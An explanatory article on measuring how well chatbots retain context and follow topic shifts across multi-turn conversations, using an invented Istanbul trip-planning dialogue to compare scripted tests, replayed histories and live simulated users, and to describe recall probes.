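# Measuring context retention and topic continuity in chatbots with simulated users

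## Why a conversation has to be scored as a whole

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, one message at a time. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The simplest way to test a chatbot is to give it a list of separate questions and score each answer. This works well enough for separate questions but poorly for conversations, where many failures depend on how a reply fits the messages before it. For example, a chatbot might suggest a steakhouse to a user who said ten minutes earlier that she eats no meat, or keep talking about flights after she has moved on to visas. Either reply could be sensible in a different conversation.

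### Roles, turns and history

A test conversation has three roles. The *assistant* is the chatbot under test. The *user*, who writes to it, is a person or a second language model playing one (a simulated user). The *judge*, also a person or a language model, reads the conversation and scores it. A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply, and the *history* is everything before the current user message.

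Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the reply. The history before turn $t$ is then

$$H_{t-1} = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

with $H_0$ empty, and the reply depends on the history and the current message together:

$$a_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, u_t).$$

The tilde means the model draws its reply from a probability distribution, so the same history and message can produce a different reply on a second run.

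OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as independent and stateless. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software around it sends the earlier messages again each time. Anthropic's *Context windows* page for Claude likewise defines the input at each turn as all previous conversation history plus the current user message. At turn 8, the assistant "remembers" turn 1 only in the sense that the text of turn 1 is in its input again.

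The model's input also includes its own earlier replies, mistakes included, and these can cause errors in later replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) calls this context pollution and gives a real example. A user asks for code that clusters data with UMAP, a method for reducing data to a few dimensions, and three turns later asks for t-SNE, a different method, instead. The model copied a distance measure from its UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it caused a bug. When the earlier reply was left out of the input, the model wrote correct code.

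### A trip in eight turns

Tests of this kind often use travel planning, probably because travellers add constraints quickly. In this invented conversation, a woman plans a week in Istanbul. The last column gives, for each turn, a reply that would look fine by itself but is wrong here.

| Turn | The user | What the reply needs from the history | Fine alone, wrong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is going to Istanbul in May with her six-year-old; is vegetarian; has 900 euros for the flights | Nothing yet | – |
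| 2 | Asks what flights there are from Dublin | Istanbul, May, two seats, 900 euros | Fares for one adult |
| 3 | Wants to leave after nine in the morning | The same, plus the flights already on offer | A ten o'clock flight at 980 euros for two |
| 4 | Changes the subject: do Irish citizens need a visa for Turkey? | Almost nothing; perhaps the child | The correct rule, then tips on vegetarian food |
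| 5 | Asks for a restaurant for the first evening | Istanbul, the diet, the child | A popular grill house |
| 6 | Asks for one that serves dinner earlier | The last suggestion, the diet, the child | A fish restaurant that opens at five |
| 7 | Mentions that she can now go up to 1,100 euros | That the 900 euros were for flights | More expensive restaurants |
| 8 | Returns to the flights: which one should she book? | Two seats, after nine, 1,100 euros and not 900 | Rules out a direct flight at 1,050 euros as too expensive |

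Every turn after the first can fail in this way, some more easily than others. Turn 7 is the trickiest because the message does not mention flights and the last two exchanges were about restaurants. Turn 8 requires the most context, since the chatbot must combine a fact from turn 1, a wish from turn 3 and a correction from turn 7, with three turns on visas and restaurants in between.

Turn 4 is the only turn that could be answered without the history. Such turns are common. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify user messages in logs of real conversations, and it labeled 36.4% of those in multi-turn chats as self-contained.

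### Forgetting the diet, and dragging it along

*Context retention* means that the assistant's replies stay consistent with what either side wrote earlier and use it where it matters. *Topic continuity* means that the assistant keeps to the user's subject, drops it when the user does, and picks it up again when the user returns to it.

The grill house at turn 5 is a failure of retention with continuity intact. She asked about restaurants and got a restaurant. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, a set of deliberately flawed conversations for testing judges, include a close relative under the name "instruction forgetting": the user sets a condition early, and a later reply violates it while remaining plausible. The plausibility is what makes it hard to catch. (To say that an assistant "forgets" is shorthand, of course. The word "vegetarian" is still in the input at turn 5, and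 the reply simply does not fit it.)

The visa reply at turn 4 has the opposite fault. The assistant remembers the diet but mentions it in an answer about something unrelated. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this irrelevance, which they define as adding remembered details to a reply when the question does not call for them. On questions unrelated to the user's stored interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it had no memory of the user, and 38.0 with one of the memory systems they tested. GPT-4o-mini is now an old and small model, but memory lowered the scores of all the models they tested.

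A single score is therefore not enough. A test that only counts how many of the user's details appear in the replies rewards the visa reply for mentioning her diet, and a test that only checks whether a reply is on topic passes the grill house. The two faults can also occur together. An assistant that answers turn 7 with expensive restaurants has lost both the subject of the 900 euros and the fact that they were for flights, and choosing which fault to blame seems a bit arbitrary.

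### Memory within a conversation and across conversations

In the eight turns above, everything the assistant needs is in its input. A model's *context window* limits how much text it can take in at once, but according to Anthropic, most of its current models accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the trip conversation would fill a tiny fraction of that. A lack of room therefore doesn't explain why the assistant forgot the diet at turn 5. Anthropic also warns on the same page that accuracy and recall decline as the input grows, so a larger window doesn't guarantee that a model will use its contents well.

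Now suppose she comes back a week later, opens a new chat and asks for a lunch place in Istanbul. The history is empty again. As *CALMem* (2026) puts the point, a new conversation begins with zero memory whatever the size of the window. If the assistant is to know about the diet, some software has to have written it down during the first conversation, and has to find it and place it in the input of the second. With $S$ for the store and $M_t$ for what the software fetches from it at turn $t$, the reply becomes

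$$a_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid M_t, H_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad M_t = \text{fetch}(S, H_{t-1}, u_t).$$

If the chatbot then suggests a steakhouse in the second conversation, there are at least three possible causes. The diet never reached $S$, or it was in $S$ but was not included in $M_t$, or it was in the input but the model wrote a reply that did not fit the diet. Only the last can occur in the original eight turns, as long as the software sends the full history.

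Companies make choices at each of those steps when they build commercial products. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, saved notes during the chat and depended on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. Since 2025, a background process has also drawn memories from past chats. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says the product does not keep every detail or search the user's past for every reply.

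In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) tested recall with a six-turn trip-planning conversation in which the user states five lasting constraints early on and asks for all of them at the end. The assistant could see only the last four messages, so the constraints were no longer in its input when the question came. Four models, from the small GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5, were run five times each, and none recalled a single constraint in any run. Telling the models that they could see only part of the history made no difference. The result shows how completely recall depends on the text being in the input. It gives little evidence of how good the models are, since the design puts the answer out of reach (Khan and Lipizzi call the zero a designed floor).

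They then gave the models tools for saving and fetching notes, and average recall rose to between 3.6 and 4.8 out of five. The remaining misses came from fetching, since the store had kept all 244 notes. The models had saved the same constraint several times in different words and then made a single fetch of eight notes, so duplicates crowded out the rest. Filtering out duplicates raised the averages to 4.8 or higher.

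One remedy did even better without a memory store. Khan and Lipizzi told the models to end every reply with a line restating all constraints so far, and recall was perfect in all twenty runs. Such an assistant would be ideal if we only counted recalled facts, but it would also repeat the user's diet below an answer about visa rules, where it is irrelevant.

The two kinds of memory differ in whether the information is still in the model's input. Information most often leaves the input when a session ends, but in a long conversation it can leave earlier. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can drop the oldest messages first, and it also offers *compaction*, which replaces the early part of a long conversation with a summary. After enough turns, a user's "I'm vegetarian" may survive only if the summary includes it. The assistant in *Momento* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several sessions,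 keeps the most recent 80% of its text budget word for word and condenses what is older, while a language model writes database queries to fetch earlier sessions. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, therefore sorts memory by whether it lasts for a single turn, for a conversation, or permanently.

If ChatGPT's memory is on, an assistant that finds a vegetarian restaurant at turn 5 may be using a detail saved from yesterday's run of the same test. A test of memory within one conversation should therefore use one of OpenAI's temporary chats, which create no memories and can start without the existing ones.

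### What scores for single replies leave out

Researchers first scored chatbot replies with metrics borrowed from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, measures how many of a reply's short word sequences, usually of one to four words, also occur in a reference answer, with a penalty for replies that are too short. This is reasonable for translation, because two good translations of a sentence tend to share words, but two good replies to the same message may have few words in common. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), someone suggests seeing a movie. The reference answer declines and suggests something active instead. The program's reply, which agrees and mentions a film about Turing, is sensible but has a BLEU score of 0.

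The same work compared the scores with human ratings. The four-word version of BLEU had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.34 on Twitter conversations and 0.12 on technical support chats, the latter too low to distinguish from zero in that sample. Ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020) found that the noise did not average out when BLEU was used to rank whole systems instead of single replies. BLEU's rankings did not correlate with human rankings at all.

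Matching words against a reference reply can also miss retention failures, because these often involve a single wrong word. If the reference at turn 5 is "Try the vegetarian place by the Galata Tower; it has a children's menu", a reply that says "steak" instead of "vegetarian" still matches twelve of the thirteen words.

A judge who understands the reply avoids that problem, but only if the judge also sees the relevant earlier turns. Given only $u_5$ and $a_5$, even a perfect judge has no reason to mark down the grill house. A judge who sees too little can also mark down a good reply. DeepEval's *Multi-Turn Evaluation*, a guide from a maker of testing software, points out that a reply can seem irrelevant in isolation but be perfectly appropriate given what came up three turns before. A correct reply to turn 7, about a direct flight now within reach, would seem irrelevant to anyone who had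 read only the two turns about restaurants.

Averaging scores over turns can hide a failure to use context. If a third of the messages are self-contained, an assistant that ignores the history can still do well on that third. A user also needs the whole conversation to go right, which is harder to achieve than a good average. Suppose each of eight replies has a 95% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. All eight are acceptable in only $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of conversations. The replies are surely not independent, since each becomes part of the input for the next, but the gap between single-turn and whole-conversation success also appears in practice. *All Required, In Order* (2026), on dialogue in healthcare, reports that success at single turns rarely translates into meeting the requirements of the whole encounter.

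Models also do somewhat worse in conversation when they don't need to remember anything. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) put self-contained requests at the end of a related conversation and had a judge compare each model's reply with its reply to the same request on its own. If the conversation had no effect, the in-conversation reply would win half the time. It won less than half the time for nine of the ten models, including 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat. Testing those nine on separate questions would therefore have overrated how well they reply in conversation, though mostly by a modest amount.

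Scoring one reply at a time is enough for the grill house case if the judge can see the history. But it misses faults that only appear as a pattern, like asking her three times which passports they hold, or bringing up the child in every reply until it grates. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) reports an evaluation from online selling that cut 21 model conversations at 50 points and judged the AI's next message at each. The AI won 19 of these comparisons, lost 19 and tied 12, and it scored higher on empathy and relevance. Its strategy still failed over whole conversations because of when and how often it acted, which a single message can't show.

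## Supplying the user's turns

Testing a chatbot on whole conversations requires user turns, and having people write them is slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowdworkers for 909 conversations with nine chatbots. Each conversation took more than twenty minutes, and the whole collection cost about $10,000. Few teams can repeat that for every new version of an assistant, and a second round with different people would not be directly comparable with the first.

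Most tests use one of three substitutes for a human user. In a *scripted test*, the tester writes all the user's messages in advance and the assistant answers them one after another. With a *replayed history*, the assistant receives an existing conversation and adds one reply. In a *live simulation*, a second program, now usually a language model, writes each user message after reading the assistant's last reply.

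### Scripts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which became a model for later benchmarks. It has 80 handwritten two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and roleplay. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. This tests whether the assistant can work with its own last reply, but two turns give it little chance to forget anything.

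Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote longer scripts for *MT-Eval*, which has 168 dialogues of about seven turns each. The dialogues cover four patterns found in logs of real chats: the user relies on something from much earlier in the conversation, asks several things about one topic, refines a request, or follows up on the last answer.

They also measured how much an assistant's earlier mistakes hurt its later replies. Five models answered the same user messages twice, once with their own earlier replies in the history and once with correct replies in their place. On the tasks that depend on the first turn, Vicuna-13B rose from 4.64 to 7.32 out of ten and Mixtral from 3.21 to 7.11, while GPT-4 rose only from 9.71 to 9.89. Some of the gain probably comes from the correct replies serving as examples, not from the absence of errors. GPT-4's small gain is hard to interpret because the correct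 replies were its own output after a human check. All five models are old, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date, but Huang and colleagues found the same mechanism, context pollution, in more recent models.

In *MT-Bench-101*, by Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), the assistant continues at each turn from a history of correct replies instead of its own. GPT-4 wrote the 1,388 dialogues, which cover 13 tasks, including "context memory" and "topic shift", and a dialogue stayed in the set only if five human annotators all considered it good. The researchers use the lowest score at any turn as the score for the dialogue, on the grounds that one failed reply can spoil a conversation.

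Bai and colleagues wanted smoother dialogues and a fairer comparison, but a plain script may give neither. In the Istanbul trip example, the user asks at turn 6 for a restaurant that serves dinner earlier. This makes sense if the assistant has just suggested a restaurant. If it has instead asked which part of the city she is staying in, the script stays the same, and she seems not to have read the question. Approved replies solve this problem, but then the assistant under test writes only the reply that the judge is scoring.

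### Replayed histories

In that case, the tester may as well score only the last reply. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) did this with 273 conversations of up to ten turns. Leading models already had near-perfect scores on MT-Bench, but the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed only 41.4% of MultiChallenge.

The largest category, with 113 conversations, is "inference memory". In one example, a user looks for an Italian restaurant in Chicago for a dinner with his girlfriend and mentions that she has a nut allergy. Later he asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, without asking about the allergy, so the assistant has to notice by itself that it matters. The other categories cover instructions from the first turn that apply to the whole conversation (69 conversations), returns to an earlier version of a text or plan (41), and consistency with the assistant's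 earlier statements when the user questions them (50).

The judge is a language model that receives the final reply and a yes-or-no question written by a person, here whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The judge agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when given such questions, and 36% of the time when it had to read the whole conversation and determine what mattered.

The histories came from a live simulation. One model planned a conversation meant to make an assistant fail, another wrote the user's messages from the plan, and one of six leading models of the time replied. The planner revised its plan after every turn and saved the conversation once the assistant had failed. Human annotators then edited the results and kept a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed it. This makes the test hard but also biased against those six models, as Scale Labs'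 *MultiChallenge*, the page with the official ranking, acknowledges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of them, so the 41.4% probably understates how good the models of the time were.

Scores have since doubled. In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel's *MultiChallenge Update* reported a top score of 65.67%, for Gemini 3 Pro, and suggested that 66% might be a soft ceiling. By October, Scale Labs listed three models above that level, with GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95%, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70% and Muse Spark at 75.52%. The margins of error are four to five points, and Scale ranks one model above another only if their intervals don't overlap, so these three would share first place. These scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025, because Gupta and Siegel changed the judge and revised 54 of the tasks. As of March, the hardest tasks were those that involved returning to earlier versions. The average model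 passed about 38.5% of them, and the best passed 57.5%.

Replay gives the cleanest comparison between assistants, since all of them receive exactly the same text. But none of them wrote the history it continues from, so replay misses the effects of an assistant's own earlier replies. If an assistant restates the user's constraints as it goes along, like the one in Khan and Lipizzi's experiment, replay doesn't measure whether that habit helps. Another assistant might have mixed up the budget at turn 3 and never recovered, and replay would miss that too.

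### Live simulation

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) shows what changes when the user can react. It tested assistants that can call outside services, such as a sports database, on 2,620 problems. In one problem, the user asks when the big game is, without saying that he means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October. Each of the nine assistants ended up in a different conversation. GPT-OSS asked which sport he meant, failed to find the schedule and invented one that included a home game on October 25. The simulated user had no way of knowing that the schedule was invented, and next asked what time that game started.

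The assistant's reply therefore affected what it was asked later, as it would with a real user. In InfoQ's *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, a November 2026 podcast with Zhou Yu, this dependence on earlier replies is the main argument for simulation over fixed benchmarks. But it also makes scores harder to compare. The other assistants were not asked about October 25, and some of the difference between their scores comes from the different questions. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty they measure comes partly from the simulated user.

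| | Scripted test | Replayed history | Live simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Writing the messages, then one reply per turn | Building and reviewing each history, then one reply per conversation | Writing a user specification, then two models per turn, plus checks |
| Repeatability | Same user messages in every run | Same input in every run | A new conversation in every run |
| Comparability between assistants | Same messages, but different histories | Identical input | Different messages and histories |
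| Assistant lives with its own replies | Yes, unless the tester replaces them | No | Yes |
| User can answer a question | No | No | Yes |

Live simulation uses the most computing of the three, but it is still much cheaper than human evaluation. Dou and colleagues put the cost of their simulated users at less than 3% of that of human evaluation.

The best format depends on the question. Replay is probably the best way to find out which of two assistants makes better use of a given context. A script is good enough for checking that a new version of an assistant is no worse than the last. Judging whether a conversation as a whole succeeds requires live simulation, because it is the only one of the three formats that lets the user respond to what the assistant did. Fixing what the user asks at each point and leaving only the wording to the simulator makes live conversations somewhat easier to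 compare.

### What each side knows

Dou and colleagues write live simulation as a loop of two draws. In the notation used so far, with $I_u$ for the user's private information, $W_u$ for her writing style and $I_a$ for whatever the assistant has besides the conversation (a company's rules, say),

$$u_t \sim q(\,\cdot \mid I_u, W_u, H_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid I_a, H_{t-1}, u_t).$$

The simulator $q$ samples a message, the assistant $p$ samples a reply, both go into the history, and the loop repeats. A script is the special case in which $q$ ignores the history and always produces the prepared message.

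The simulated user and the assistant must hold different information, or they have nothing to talk about. If the assistant's input included $I_u$ from the start, it could plan the whole trip in one reply. The simulated user's input must be restricted too. In *ToolTurns*, the simulated user sees only the visible conversation, not the assistant's database calls, which is why it believed there was a game on October 25.

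When the user reveals a fact, it moves from $I_u$ into the history $H$. Before that, the assistant can get the fact by asking, and a test measures how well the assistant clarifies a request. Afterward, the assistant should no longer need to ask, and the test measures retention. The two are easy to mix up in a live simulation because the simulator may reveal a fact earlier or later than the tester planned.

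The simulator should also not be told which messages are probes (planned messages whose correct answer depends on something said earlier). If it is told that turn 5 tests whether the chatbot remembers the user's diet, it may well ask for a restaurant "that works for me", which hints to the chatbot that an earlier detail matters.

### From agendas to prompts

Simulated users are much older than large language models. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) needed one to train a spoken tourist guide in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, because training took on the order of ten thousand dialogues and recorded collections typically had about a thousand. More recordings would not have solved the problem. Schatzmann and Young (2009) explain in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* that a system that learns by trying out different paths through a dialogue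 cannot use a fixed collection directly. A recording doesn't contain the user's reply to a question that the original system never asked. Replayed histories have the same limit today.

An agenda-based simulated user has a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints (for example, a bar in the centre that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of things the user still has to communicate, with the most urgent at the top and a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn, the simulator takes one or more items off the top, and it may add new ones in response to the system's answer.

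In their example, the user asks for a bar that serves beer. The system understands "wine bar" and asks about the price range. The program adds the answer "cheap" to the stack and puts a correction of the drink above it. The user therefore says "No, beer please!" first, and the answer about price stays on the stack for the next turn. When the system finds Murphy's on Main Square, it has given the name and address, so the program drops the requests for them. The user asks for the phone number and gets it, and only the goodbye is left.

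Such a user cannot forget its goal or invent a fact, as its successors can. When 40 people tried a tourist guide trained entirely on simulated users, it recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations. Schatzmann and colleagues had set that simulator's probabilities by hand. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* and *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* (Keizer, Gasic and colleagues) later estimated these probabilities from real dialogues. However, someone still has to list every kind of thing a user might communicate, which is feasible for bars, hotels and restaurants in a fictitious town but not for open conversation.

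Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, replaced the stack with a paragraph of English. Their assistant is a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, and GPT-4 plays the customer. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her paragraph tells the model to make both requests together. If only one is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The paragraph also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The assistant never receives this paragraph. The simulated customer isn't shown the assistant's database calls, and it ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

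The part about saving money is there so that only one outcome is correct. A program can then score the assistant by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one and checking that the assistant mentioned both amounts. If the instruction left out how Mei wants to pay, she might choose differently from run to run, and an assistant that did everything right could fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each instruction, read the transcript, added any missing details and ran it again. They ran each shop task more than 40 times in total and inspected the tasks with few successes.

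Because both sides draw their messages at random, repeated runs of a task also show how reliable the assistant is. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that *all* of $k$ runs succeed. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which they then average over tasks. An assistant that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^4 of only $15/70 \approx 21\%$. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Newer benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) have kept the basic design, with a user model that works from a predefined goal and an assistant that calls tools.

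Models prompted to play the user were trained as assistants, and Dou and colleagues found their messages too long and too polite for a user. Some researchers therefore train models to write the user's turns. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes UserLM, which learned from human conversations to write messages that fit a given intent, and HumanLM, which uses reinforcement learning to bring its messages closer to those of real users. *Mind2Dialogue* instead keeps a record of the user's mood, trust and unresolved goals, which a model updates at every turn.

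### Building the traveller

The Istanbul conversation needs a simulated user of its own. Her *goal* is to choose a flight for two, find a restaurant for the first evening and learn whether she needs a visa. Like Mei Davis, she needs a fallback preference. If no flight fits, she would rather leave earlier in the morning than pay more.

Her *private facts* are a closed list with exact values: Istanbul, May, Dublin, two Irish passports, a six-year-old, vegetarian, 900 euros for the flights and later 1,100, departure after nine. If the assistant asks about anything else, she has no preference. This rule matters because models tend to invent missing details. In another run of the *ToolTurns* basketball problem, the assistant gave up on finding the date, and the simulated user said he had just looked it up himself and it was October 28, against Sacramento. Nothing in the dialogue supported this.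 The prompt prohibited attributing invented facts to the assistant, but he had presented this one as his own.

The *user profile* describes what the simulated user already knows. For simulated maths students, Dou and colleagues record whether the student knows each concept in a problem well, partly understands it, struggles with it or has not met it yet. The traveller's profile only needs to specify that she books flights regularly but has never been to Turkey and doesn't know the districts of Istanbul. Without these details, the simulator may draw on all the information about the city in a language model's training data and ask questions that no first-time visitor would.

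The *disclosure rule* is the hardest part to enforce. *ToolTurns* prompts the simulator to reveal the withheld facts naturally when the assistant asks, and not all at once. But in the basketball problem, when one assistant asked which sport or game the user meant, the simulator gave the league, the city, the team and the month, which was everything it had. It is safer to have a small program hold the list of facts and pass each one to the simulator only at the step where it should be revealed. The simulator can't reveal the 1,100 euros at turn 2 if the figure is not in its input.

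Setting an allowed range of message lengths controls much of the *writing style*. Dou and colleagues take the range from real conversations and widen it slightly, so that 3 to 43 becomes 1 to 45, because models don't keep to exact lengths. The traveller writes 5 to 20 words, without greetings or thanks (except at turn 1, where she has more to tell). Short messages are more realistic and also leave less room for repetition.

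Her *patience* is the number of questions she answers before moving on, which is two per step. In *ToolTurns*, each request can take up to ten visible messages, and the simulator can also give up early. The limit should be the same for every assistant. The *stopping rule* is that the conversation ends after the reply to step 8. It should not depend on whether she seems satisfied, because a polite simulator may be satisfied by turn 5.

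The schedule then looks like this. It counts steps and not turns, because each question from the assistant adds a turn.

| Step | She writes that she | New fact | Must not mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is planning a trip and gives the details | Istanbul, May, child of six, vegetarian, 900 euros for flights | – |
| 2 | wants to know what flights there are | From Dublin | Month, child, number of seats, budget |
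| 3 | wants to leave later in the day | After nine | Number of seats, budget |
| 4 | wonders about a visa | Irish citizens | Diet, child |
| 5 | needs a restaurant for the first evening | None | Diet, child |
| 6 | would like one that serves dinner earlier | Earlier dinner | Diet, child, the reason for eating early |
| 7 | can go up to 1,100 euros now | The new amount | That it is for flights |
| 8 | wants to know which flight to book | None | Number of seats, departure time, either amount |

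The last column keeps the test valid. If the simulator writes "Can you find us a restaurant for the first evening, nothing with meat?" at step 5, the message sounds natural, but an assistant can answer it correctly without using turn 1. This mistake is hard to notice afterwards because it raises the scores instead of causing a visible failure.

Two situations need their own rules. If the assistant asks at step 5 whether the traveller has any dietary requirements, she answers in as few words as possible. The tester records the question, because the answer was already in the history and the restaurant that follows no longer shows whether the assistant retained the diet. If the assistant suggests the grill house, the traveller doesn't object and only asks about dinner times. This is not very realistic, but an objection would remind the assistant of the diet just before step 6, when it matters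 again. The alternative is to let her complain and leave the diet out of the score for step 6. That makes the conversation more natural, but it loses a measurement for the very assistants that forget.

### Catching the simulator's mistakes

A simulator with a good specification still makes mistakes, and it's best to catch them before the assistant replies. For *leaked facts*, a program can search each message for words that are off limits at that step, such as "vegetarian", "meat", "child" or "900". This takes little compute and catches literal repetitions. Catching a paraphrase like "no kebab places, please" requires a language model to check the message against the list of forbidden facts.

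*Forgotten goals* are rare when a program keeps the schedule, but the simulator can still write a message that doesn't ask for what the step requires. The checking model can therefore also check whether the message makes the required request, such as asking for a restaurant for the first evening.

In *role confusion*, the simulator reverts to acting as an assistant, for example by offering help or recommending a restaurant. One of the automatic checks in *Mind2Dialogue* is that the roles in a transcript alternate, but a transcript can pass this check even when both sides write like assistants. Catching role confusion requires a separate check of whether a traveller could have written the user's turns.

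*Early endings* are easy to find, since the transcript stops before step 8, but it is less clear how to handle them. Rerunning the conversations can bias the results. If the simulator tends to end conversations after bad replies, each rerun removes one of the assistant's worst conversations. The tester should at least report how many early endings each assistant had.

*ToolTurns* gives the most detailed published account of automatic checking and repair. After the simulator drafts a message, a second call to the same model checks it for eleven kinds of fault, including repetition of information already given, invented facts, ignored questions and lack of progress. If the checker finds a fault, a third call rewrites the message. Gholami and colleagues tried this on 1,272 drafts, and the checker flagged 43% of them. Rewriting reduced the number of faults detected by a separate set of fixed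 rules from 335 to 197. In a blind human comparison of 120 pairs, the rewritten message was chosen 76 times.

Whether rewriting helped depended on the fault. When the draft had ignored what the assistant said, the rewritten version won 26 of 34 comparisons. When the checker had reported wordiness, the rewritten version lost 14 of 19, perhaps because the rewriting cut something useful. The most common complaint was that a message reused the sentence pattern of an earlier one. Rewriting those messages made no clear difference, so a memory test can probably ignore that fault.

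Repair can also make the user repeat the fact that a memory test is checking, a risk that did not matter in *ToolTurns*. Of the rewritten messages, 43% opened by acknowledging the assistant's last reply, compared with 20% of the drafts. This is an improvement in ordinary conversation, but if the assistant suggests a vegetarian restaurant at step 5 and the repaired message at step 6 begins "Thanks, a vegetarian place sounds great", the user has repeated her diet. Every rewritten message should therefore be searched again for forbidden words.

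Automatic checks miss many problems. The checker in *ToolTurns* missed the invented game against Sacramento, and the fixed rules showed no difference between draft and revision in 73 of the 120 pairs, although the human choice was the revision in 45 of these. Using the same model for writing and checking may be part of the problem, since it can miss the same errors in both roles. Wang and colleagues use a different model as the judge. Scores for the quality of a simulated user can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B scored about the same as simulators in *ToolTurns*, but 43% of GPT-4o-mini's messages contained no concrete reference such as a name, compared with 19% of Qwen's. A simulated user that mentions nothing specific gives a judge little to criticize, but would be of little use in a memory test.

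Someone therefore has to read transcripts. The failed probes should come first, because a simulator's mistake can look like the assistant's. If the simulated traveller mistakenly says at step 7 that she can now spend 1,100 euros on dinner, the assistant is right to suggest expensive restaurants, even though the probe is scored as a failure. Leaked facts turn up among the passed probes, so the reader also needs a random sample of those, preferably without knowing which assistant wrote the replies. A clean sample doesn't rule out leaks. If 5% of all transcripts contained one, a random sample of sixty would still contain none about one time in twenty.

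## Testing recall and updating of details the user gave earlier

A simulated user can reveal each fact on schedule, so the tester controls what the assistant has to remember and for how long. In the simplest test, *direct questioning*, the simulated user mentions a detail, discusses other matters for a chosen number of turns and then asks the assistant for the detail. The tester compares the answer with a key. An assistant that fails is unlikely to use the detail well, but one that passes may still ignore it when it is relevant and the user doesn't ask for it.

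The user can state a detail plainly ("I'm vegetarian") or mention it while asking for something else. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a test of memory across many chats, uses the second method. For example, a user asks for help with car insurance and mentions in passing that he bought a car last month, so the assistant has to notice a fact that the user didn't stress.

The distance is the number of turns, or tokens, between the detail and the probe. The text in between contains distractors of varying strength. The exchange about visas is hardly a distractor for the flight budget, but a dinner budget of 60 euros would be a stronger one because it is also an amount of money. An earlier value of the same fact is stronger still. Longer conversations tend to have more distractors, so the tester should vary either the distance or the distractors while holding the other fixed.

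Two controls are easy and worth running. Asking the question with the planted message removed shows how often the assistant can guess the answer. Asking it with only the relevant messages in the history shows how hard the question is without distance or distractors, which account for any further drop in accuracy when the full history is included.

Asking a recall question also changes the conversation. Once the assistant has answered "in May", the month is in the history again, which makes a later question about it easier. To avoid this, the tester can ask each question in a separate copy of the history up to that point, then discard the copy. If the assistant has a memory store, each copy of the history also needs its own copy of the store.

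### Five types of probe

After turn 8 of the Istanbul conversation, the traveller could ask any of the following.

| Probe type | She asks | Right answer | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Which month did I say we're travelling? | May | Another month |
| Facts from several turns | What's my route, and how early can I leave? | Dublin to Istanbul, after nine | The route without the time |
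| Order in time | What did I ask about between the flights and the restaurant? | The visa | The dinner time |
| Changed fact | How much can I spend on the flights? | 1,100 euros | 900 euros |
| Fact never given | Which hotel did I say I'd booked? | She hasn't mentioned one | Any hotel |

If the simulated user asked whether the visa came before or after the restaurant, an assistant with no memory would guess correctly half the time, so the question's wording matters. The last row is informative only alongside the others, because an assistant that always replies "you didn't tell me" gets it right every time.

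Marking answers only as right or wrong also hides what kind of error the chatbot made. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, sort answers into the current value, an old value of the same fact, a value belonging to some other fact, and everything else. With these categories, a wrong answer of 900 euros, the old figure for flights, counts as a failure to update, while a wrong answer of 60 euros, the figure for dinner, counts as confusing two facts.

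### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

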